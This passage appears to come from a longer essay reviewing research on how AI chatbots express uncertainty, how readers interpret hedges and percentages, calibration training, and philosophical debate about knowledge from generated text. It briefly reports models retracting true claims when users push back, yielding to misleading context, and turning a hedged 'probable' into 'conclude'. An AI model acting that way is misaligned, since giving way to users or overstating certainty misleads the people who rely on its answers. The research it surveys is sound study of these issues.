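An earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), found that hedging led participants to give better answers. In it, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. Some of them saw hedges in half of those answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

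First-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less. People also gave more correct answers, apparently because they followed fewer of the system's wrong ones. General hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of hedge could itself be due to chance, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better.

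The hedges were spread at random over right and wrong answers, so they gave no information about which answers were right. A participant who replaced every hedged answer with a coin toss would have been right just as often as the system. The gain in accuracy must have come from something else, most likely the linked sources and web searches that participants were free to use. A hedge can be useful as a reminder to check, but that doesn't help a reader who has nothing to check against. If a system is right 90% of the time, random hedges could even do harm by putting people off correct answers.

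Highlighting doubtful words shows readers which part of a sentence is in question. For example, it could mark "1634" and leave "engraver" unmarked. Warren and colleagues describe a study by Do and colleagues in which highlighting text by its factuality made answers easier to check and increased trust. In a study of programmers, highlighting the code they were likely to edit helped them finish faster, and they preferred it. But another study found that highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

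Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a reader accepts 100 answers, 80 of which are right. If highlights lead the reader to reject ten wrong answers and ten right ones, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 80% to about 88%. Someone ordering a gravestone would probably welcome the higher accuracy, but someone doing a pub quiz would lose ten points.

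Percentages have done worse with readers than their precision might suggest. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, many of the screenshots of chatbot answers showed high or low confidence, for example through a label, a sentence or a figure of 85% or 30%. High confidence raised the average accuracy rating only from 3.62 to 3.77, and the effect did not differ significantly between formats. If readers had taken 85% and 30% literally, the gap should have been much wider. Before they learned whether the answer was right, readers trusted the chatbot slightly less with percentages than with plain labels.

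Those are effects on opinion, since nobody in the experiment was asked to act on an answer. For decisions, Kim and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues, which predates today's chatbots. In that study, people classified sentiment and answered questions better when they were shown a system's numerical confidence.

The response may be weak partly because people disagree about what the number measures. In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. A developer could prevent some of this confusion by printing "About 70 in 100 claims like this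 one turn out to be true" instead of "70% confident".

When participants in the experiment learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell more if the chatbot had shown high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. Caution might protect a chatbot's reputation, but showing readers 50% on claims that are true 70% of the time still understates how likely those claims are to be true.

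### What "probably" means

Words are even less exact than percentages, although most people find them more natural. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on how it began:

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
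| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All these percentages are multiples of four, so each may come from only about 25 responses. They also measure how often people relied on an answer, which may differ from how likely they thought it was to be true. For example, if everyone took "I'm not sure" to mean a 40% chance of being true and relied only on answers above 50%, the reliance rate would be 0%.

The chat models in the study used this phrase 2,338 times, by far the most of any hedge, compared with 748 times for "I'm not entirely sure". If a model uses it for every answer between 10% and 60%, readers cannot tell a fair guess from one that is probably wrong.

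Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. The sentences used 14 expressions of uncertainty, ranging from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", and people answered in steps of five percentage points. The statements were about unknown people, so participants' own knowledge couldn't influence their answers.

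As a group, the participants in Belem and colleagues' study put expressions of uncertainty in a sensible order, but individuals varied a good deal in the numbers they gave. On average, the most common number for an expression made up only 28% of the answers. If a model writes that Haverbeke was "probably" born in 1634, one reader may well take that to mean 60% and another 80%, though the model's reliability is the same for both. Belem and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the seriousness of an event and people's opinion of the speaker changed how they read such words. The participants in their study all lived in the United States, and "very likely" may not have an exact equivalent in other languages.

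In one study, people and language models assigned numbers to a speaker's expressions of uncertainty, such as "possible". Seven of the ten models chose numbers closer to the group's usual choice than individual people did. However, the models' numbers reflected what they had learned about the statement, not just what the speaker believed. For general knowledge statements, the six best models gave the same expressions numbers that were seven points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true. For "possible", the gap was nearly 50 points. People's answers changed far less.

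A language model could distort a hedge before it reaches the reader. In Belem and colleagues' example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that both described a finding as "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" in the headline about human activity and climate change, but wrote of a "possible link" in the one about vaccines and autism. The second change is arguably good for public health, but the same kind of change could turn a dictionary's "probably born in 1634" into "born in 1634". The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do this less.

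Later work tries to establish what hedges mean within whole answers. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a model wrote 50 versions of the same answer at five levels, from high confidence to refusing to reply. People annotated these versions, and the researchers used the annotated versions to compare models. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) examines whether a model's choice of words follows its own confidence.

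### Training text for the reader's forecast

If readers differ over what words mean, a developer can ask whether people end up with the right probabilities after reading a phrase, rather than whether the phrase is accurate. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if that reader's forecasts, made after reading the model's text, are calibrated.

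Llama 2 7B, a small open model, was trained in two steps to state its confidence. First, it wrote many paragraphs in reply to the same request, and a larger model merged them into one, adding confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 60% of the paragraphs gave Haverbeke's birth year as 1634 and 40% gave 1643, the merged version might read, "I'm about 60% sure he was born in 1634, but it may have been 1643." Llama was then trained to write such paragraphs itself.

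In the second step, a program played the reader. It took a question, found the possible answers in Llama's paragraph and gave each a probability. Leaving out some technical terms, Llama's reward was:

ln(probability that the reader gives to the true answer)

Suppose 1634 is right in 60% of cases like this and 1643 in the other 40%. If the model's text leads the reader to give the two dates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average reward is −0.67. If the model confidently writes 1634 and the reader gives it 0.95 and 1643 only 0.05, the average falls to −1.23. The model therefore earns the highest average reward when its text leads the reader to probabilities that match how often each date is right.

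Band and colleagues then tested the text on both human and simulated readers. The readers' forecasts were much better calibrated than forecasts based on text from a version of Llama trained only to be accurate, and they were right at least as often. The readers' confidence also varied widely, so the training hadn't just taught Llama to express its average accuracy every time. The improvement carried over to science questions and biographies, though only simulated readers judged those.

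In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, Llama's text gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren. It expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, but stated as certain that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars. Calibrated models tended to make vaguer claims like the last one, which partly explains why more of their claims were correct.

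Another weakness of the biography test is that a model, Claude 2, turned Llama's expressions of confidence into numbers. Belem and colleagues found that other models rate the same hedge as more confident when the claim is true. They didn't test Claude 2, but if it has the same bias, its numbers would make Llama's confidence look more informative than it would to a person.

A more basic limit is that the human readers were told to ignore what they already knew. Somebody who has seen one of Haverbeke's prints should combine that knowledge with the text, and the experiment doesn't show how well people do this. It also measured forecasts rather than decisions. Band and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Zhao and others that calibrated forecasts let people correctly estimate the loss from a choice, but that doesn't establish whether they then choose well.

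CURE, the 2026 method that attaches a confidence to each claim, takes a more direct approach to the same goal. It trains the stated numbers to fit the facts and doesn't model the reader. This is simpler, but it relies on a reader who sees 0.6 believing 0.6, and Warren and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that readers do.

### Whether readers ignore warnings

Evidence is mixed on whether people ignore stated uncertainty, as sceptics argue they will. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, an answer's opening phrase strongly influenced how much readers believed it, and Kim and colleagues' participants reacted even to hedges that meant nothing. But in Warren and colleagues' much larger experiment, going from low to high confidence hardly changed people's ratings.

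The difference may come from how many answers people saw. A person who reads 40 answers, some beginning "I am sure" and others "I am not sure", can compare them. Warren and colleagues' participants saw one answer with one label, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot labeled every answer "high confidence". A reader with a single sentence is in the same position, so the weaker result is probably the better guide to how they would respond.

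How much a reader learns from a hedge depends on how much more often the model hedges false claims than true ones. Suppose 80% of a model's claims are true. If it hedges 60% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones, a hedged claim has a 40% chance of being true and an unhedged one has a 90% chance. If it hedges most of the time, including 90% of the false claims and 80% of the true ones, a hedged claim has a 78% chance of being true. That is barely below the original 80%, so the reader learns almost nothing from the hedge.

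So the objection is right about indiscriminate hedging, but it doesn't count against a model that hedges often because it is often unsure. It is harder to say whether people tire even of accurate hedges. The closest evidence is from *Can Humans Tell?*, where participants who judged more than about 30 news items increasingly called everything fake. Calling everything fake is the opposite of ignoring warnings, but it is no more discerning. Participants made only about two judgements each on average, so few can have reached 30.

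Several of these results come from older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o mini and Llama 2), and readers could find it easier or harder to tell when a newer model's explanation is wrong. The findings about how people interpret "likely" or "I'm not sure" should hold for longer because they depend mainly on the people, though they could also change as people get used to chatbots.

None of the experiments followed readers over weeks of ordinary use. Regular users might learn how far to trust a chatbot's hedges by finding out later which of its claims were wrong. In Warren and colleagues' survey, only 39 of the 1,000 users said they never checked answers, so many people get some feedback of this kind. A reader who cannot check a claim about an obscure engraver gets none, and would have to rely on someone else's record of how often such claims are true.

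## Whether a well-founded probability is enough for belief

Suppose a tester has checked thousands of a model's claims about engravers' birth years and found 99% of them true. A reader who sees the model's sentence that Haverbeke was born in 1634 has good grounds to give it a probability of 0.99. Duncan Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that if the reader's only basis for believing the sentence is that a generative model wrote it, the reader doesn't know it's true, even if it is.

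Pritchard accepts that generated claims are usually right. His argument runs as follows:

- Knowledge requires safe belief, meaning a true belief that could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it.
- A source can be right nearly every time and still be one that could easily have been wrong.
- Generative AI is usually right but could easily have been wrong.
- Believing something only because generative AI produced it therefore doesn't give knowledge.

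### Reliable but not safe

Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. He thinks nobody should trust it, even though it usually opens.

Pritchard makes the same point about belief with a lottery. A ticket holder who considers only the long odds will conclude that the ticket has lost, and will almost certainly be right. But if a few balls had fallen differently, the ticket would have won and the holder would still have concluded that it had lost. Pritchard thinks the holder doesn't know that the ticket has lost, but could learn it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes great care to print the right numbers.

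The newspaper is a better basis than the odds for believing that a ticket lost, but not because it gives a higher probability. If one ticket in ten million wins and the newspaper misprints one result in 10,000, the odds alone are more reliable. An obvious difference is that the newspaper's report depends on the result of the draw, while the odds are the same whichever ticket wins.

### Whether knowledge requires safety

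The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* (2011) names Timothy Williamson, Ernest Sosa and Pritchard as the main defenders of the safety requirement, though the three define safe belief differently. Other philosophers have looked for cases of knowledge without safety.

*Safety*, a chapter in a book on the conditions for knowledge, discusses Juan Comesaña's example of a Halloween party. A guide directs guests to the host's house. If a man called Michael asks, the guide will give him the same directions, but the host will then move the party. A guest almost comes disguised as Michael but changes his mind, and the guide gives him the right directions. He seems to know where the party is, although he could easily have formed a false belief.

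In *Knowledge Under Threat*, Bogardus rejects this example and two others because in each the danger came before the person formed the belief. He offers a new one, in which someone reads the time from an excellent clock that a nearby radioactive isotope could disrupt at any moment. In *Is Safety in Danger?*, Broncano-Berrocal replies that the case only confirms that safety depends on the method someone uses to form a belief. He also argues that several ways of deciding what counts as the same method don't work.

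Nobody has an independent measure of how easily a belief could have been false, so it is also hard to judge whether the belief is safe. According to the philosophy site 3:16 AM, Williamson thinks we may sometimes have to decide whether a person knows something before we can decide whether their belief was safe. If so, someone who thinks readers gain knowledge from a good model could simply judge its errors to be remote possibilities.

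These objections weaken Pritchard's first premise, but they don't show that a chatbot's readers have knowledge. Even if a few unusual beliefs count as knowledge despite being unsafe, showing that beliefs taken from a chatbot are among them would take another argument.

### How close the errors are

Pritchard first supports his claim that generated statements could easily be wrong by pointing to hallucinations, which he thinks reveal an indifference to truth. Hallucinations show that models are sometimes badly wrong, but not that every correct answer could easily have been wrong. A batch of 100 parachutes also has a 99% success rate if one has no cord and the other 99 are sound, even though the sound ones were in no danger of failing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Kalai, which suggests that it was guessing, but a model that names Paris as the capital of France may be in no danger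 of naming another city.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tried to measure this kind of difference in 12 open models. They used a classifier to estimate from a model's activations how strongly it supports a claim. They then put other statements that the model didn't reject in front of the claim, in the form "Given x, P", and estimated the support again:

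stability of P = number of statements x that leave support for P above a threshold ÷ number of statements x tried

The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A claim's support alone explained less than half of the variation in stability, so two equally supported claims could differ a good deal in stability.

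Dies and colleagues also paired claims that had similar support but differed in stability, and challenged the models about them three times. Support for the less stable claims moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the effects were small, and the confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations. A stable claim can also be false if the model has learned somebody else's mistake.

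Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, seem at first to support Pritchard. They collected 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30, then added misleading context, which reduced its accuracy to 33.8%. In one case, the model had always correctly named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but switched to Jacob Palis when several simulated colleagues preferred him.

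In a further test with a single misleading item, however, accuracy fell by about 18% for facts where the model also did well on related questions, and by about 29% where it did badly on them. The likelihood of the misleading context arising also matters. Someone who asks about Haverbeke in a new session is unlikely to have mentioned many colleagues who got the year wrong, but a chatbot that searches the web could easily find a page with the wrong year.

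Pritchard's next piece of evidence is that chatbots usually take back a false claim as soon as a user points it out. He reasons that a confused speaker wouldn't give in so readily and a liar would insist, so the chatbot must never have been concerned with accuracy. But the chatbot may just be giving way to the user, since chatbots take back true claims too. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenging models without offering another answer makes them abandon correct short answers but doesn't lead them to correct wrong ones.

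*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) also casts doubt on complete indifference. It tested classifiers meant to detect truth from models' activations. The classifiers couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, but they were much better at predicting which answers the models would retract. Pushing the activations towards "true" made retractions rarer, and pushing towards "false" made them much more common. So a wrong answer can look the same as a right one inside the model, which is closer to an honest mistake than Pritchard allows.

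An article from Warwick Business School draws the opposite lesson from Pritchard's, counting self-correction when prompted as a reason for practical trust. Both readings require knowing how often a model retracts true claims as well as false ones. As with hedges, a reader learns nothing from a retraction if the model retracts true and false claims equally often.

Finally, Pritchard points out that an AI system may describe one image correctly and get another completely wrong, even though a person can't tell the two apart. The system could easily have been wrong about the first image too. The equivalent for Haverbeke would be a trivial rewording of the question that changes the birth year the model gives. Models certainly change their answers to some questions when the wording changes or the question is repeated, but someone would have to measure how often this happens with birth years.

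The evidence therefore shows that error could easily have occurred in only some cases. Pritchard could reply that this is enough, because a reader whose method is to believe whatever a model writes will easily end up with false beliefs, even if this particular sentence could not easily have been false. This reply depends on describing the reader's method that broadly.

### Whether a tested score changes the basis

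Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generated text if they combine it with independent support. A reader who finds Haverbeke's baptism in a parish register no longer relies on the model alone. It is less clear whether a calibration record would count as support, because it comes from outside the model but is about the model, not Haverbeke.

Suppose the model gives the birth year 1634 a confidence of 0.99, and testers have found that 999 in 1,000 claims about obscure birth years with that score are true. A reader who accepts only claims with that score uses a narrower method than one who believes everything the model writes. Pritchard might answer that this reader is still in the ticket holder's position, because one claim in 1,000 is false and the reader would believe it too. But he thinks people can know things from reading a newspaper, even though they also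 believe the occasional misprint.

How the model arrived at the year seems to be what matters. If it learned 1634 from a dictionary that took the date from a parish register, its answer depends on when Haverbeke was born, much as the newspaper's report depends on the draw. If it guessed 1634 and happened to be right, its answer doesn't depend on the birth date, but a calibration record counts both answers as true.

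A very good record is evidence that most high-scoring answers are not guesses, since a model that guessed birth years could hardly be right 999 times in 1,000. Some readers of such answers may therefore have knowledge, though they couldn't tell whether the answer they read was a lucky guess. How safe the belief seems also depends on whether the method of forming it is described as "believing this model" or "believing this model's 0.99 claims about birth years". This is the reference class problem again, and philosophers have no agreed way to choose the method, just as statisticians have no agreed way to choose the group.

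### Trusting a system nobody can explain

Other philosophers give a good track record more weight than Pritchard does. Baron (2025) argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that AI doesn't have to be explainable to deserve the kinds of trust that suit it. Some kinds of trust, such as expecting a friend to act out of goodwill, do require an explanation, but he thinks it is a mistake to trust AI in that way.

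In the ABC radio interview *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron imagines finding an alien device that recommends recipes. If it keeps suggesting dishes the owner likes, the owner can reasonably rely on it, even if nobody could ever explain how it works. He says we can likewise measure a medical AI's accuracy by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have, as long as the test covers a wide range of cases.

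*Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (Fan, 2025) argues against Baron that AI systems are too opaque to be appropriate objects of trust. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) defends Baron and argues that a sound record supports trust more strongly than Fan thinks. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) makes the case for explanations.

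Demanding a full explanation would rule out a lot of human expertise too. Peters (2024) makes this comparison in *Living with Uncertainty*, as part of a debate about AI in science, and argues that trust doesn't require full transparency. A reader of a dictionary of engravers can't reconstruct how its author weighed two conflicting records either.

Still, an explanation can reveal a risk that a record doesn't show. A parachute that nearly jams every time could have the same record as one that opens smoothly, and only someone who examined the mechanism would notice the difference. An explanation could also show whether a record for painters is likely to hold for engravers. A reader who can't check birth years needs an explanation more than the owner of the recipe device, who tastes every dish and will soon notice if the recipes get worse.

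### Giving a model's answer its due weight

If a model has a good record, the reader still has to decide what to do with other evidence. Some philosophers hold that when an authority is more reliable than we are, its verdict should replace our own reasons, because mixing in weaker reasons would only make us less accurate. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this for AI and argues that its output should be one reason among others. By default, users should defer to a system with an established advantage, but they should withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

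- The claim lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify for default deference. *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* (Lange, 2026) extends the idea to systems that don't deserve trust. Their output can still count as a reason for belief, weighted by their demonstrated reliability and adjusted to the context. Lange leaves open whether people can keep weighing output this way, since long use encourages them to treat a chatbot as a person.

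Bayes' rule is a natural way to decide how much weight to give the model's answer. The answer from the model that is right about 80% of birth years multiplied the odds of 1634 by 196. If the reader has seen a print that Haverbeke signed in 1648, when someone born in 1634 would have been only 14, they start with a probability of 0.002 for 1634 instead of 0.02. The model's answer raises that to about 0.28. A reader who let the answer replace the evidence of the print would still give 1634 a probability of 0.8.

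For a reader with no other evidence, the two approaches give the same number, because there is nothing to weigh against the model's answer.

### When 0.9 is enough to act on

A reader may have to act without settling whether they know the date. Let *p* be the probability that the year is right, *G* the gain from using a right year, *L* the loss from using a wrong one and *C* the cost of a check that settles the matter. The average results are:

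- Use the year at once: p × G − (1 − p) × L
- Check first, and use the year only if it is right: p × G − C
- Leave the year out: 0

Suppose *p* is 0.9 and a visit to an archive costs €60. With invented gains and losses, the best choice depends on how the reader will use the date:

| Use of the year | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Use at once | Check first | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
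| Note in a sale catalogue | €20 | €50 | **€13** | −€42 | €0 |
| Restored gravestone | €500 | €3,000 | €150 | **€390** | €0 |
| Written guarantee to a buyer | €50 | €2,000 | −€155 | −€15 | **€0** |

If the year has a 0.9 probability of being correct, using it is better than leaving it out as long as the loss from a wrong year is less than nine times the gain from a correct one. Checking the year first is better than using it immediately if the check costs less than a tenth of that loss. A check is worth less if it might be wrong. If no archive has the answer, the gravestone's owner can only use the year or leave it out, and on these figures using it is better.

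A probability of 0.99 would change the advice about the gravestone. Using the year at once would be worth €465 on average, compared with €435 for checking first. The owner could reasonably have 1634 carved without checking, even if Pritchard is right that they don't know the year is correct.

Pritchard would object that risk depends on how easily the bad outcome could happen, not only on how probable it is. He says parachutists carry a reserve so that they couldn't easily end up without a working parachute, not because the main one is unreliable. But a reserve also makes that outcome less probable. If each parachute fails independently one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000. For a single jump, a 1% risk of death seems equally bad whether it comes from a parachute that nearly jams every time or from a 1% chance that the parachute has a hidden defect.

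Near misses matter more when conditions change. A parachute that nearly jams in dry weather may jam often in the rain. Similarly, a model's probability of 0.9 may no longer be accurate when the settings change, as Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests showed for a different guarantee. A reader who suspects this should use a lower probability in the calculation.

Repeating the claim to other people needs more care than acting on it. If the cataloguer writes only "born in 1634", readers of the sale catalogue may assume the date came from a register. Some may treat the catalogue as confirmation when a chatbot gives them the same year. Adding "according to a language model" would let readers decide whether to check.
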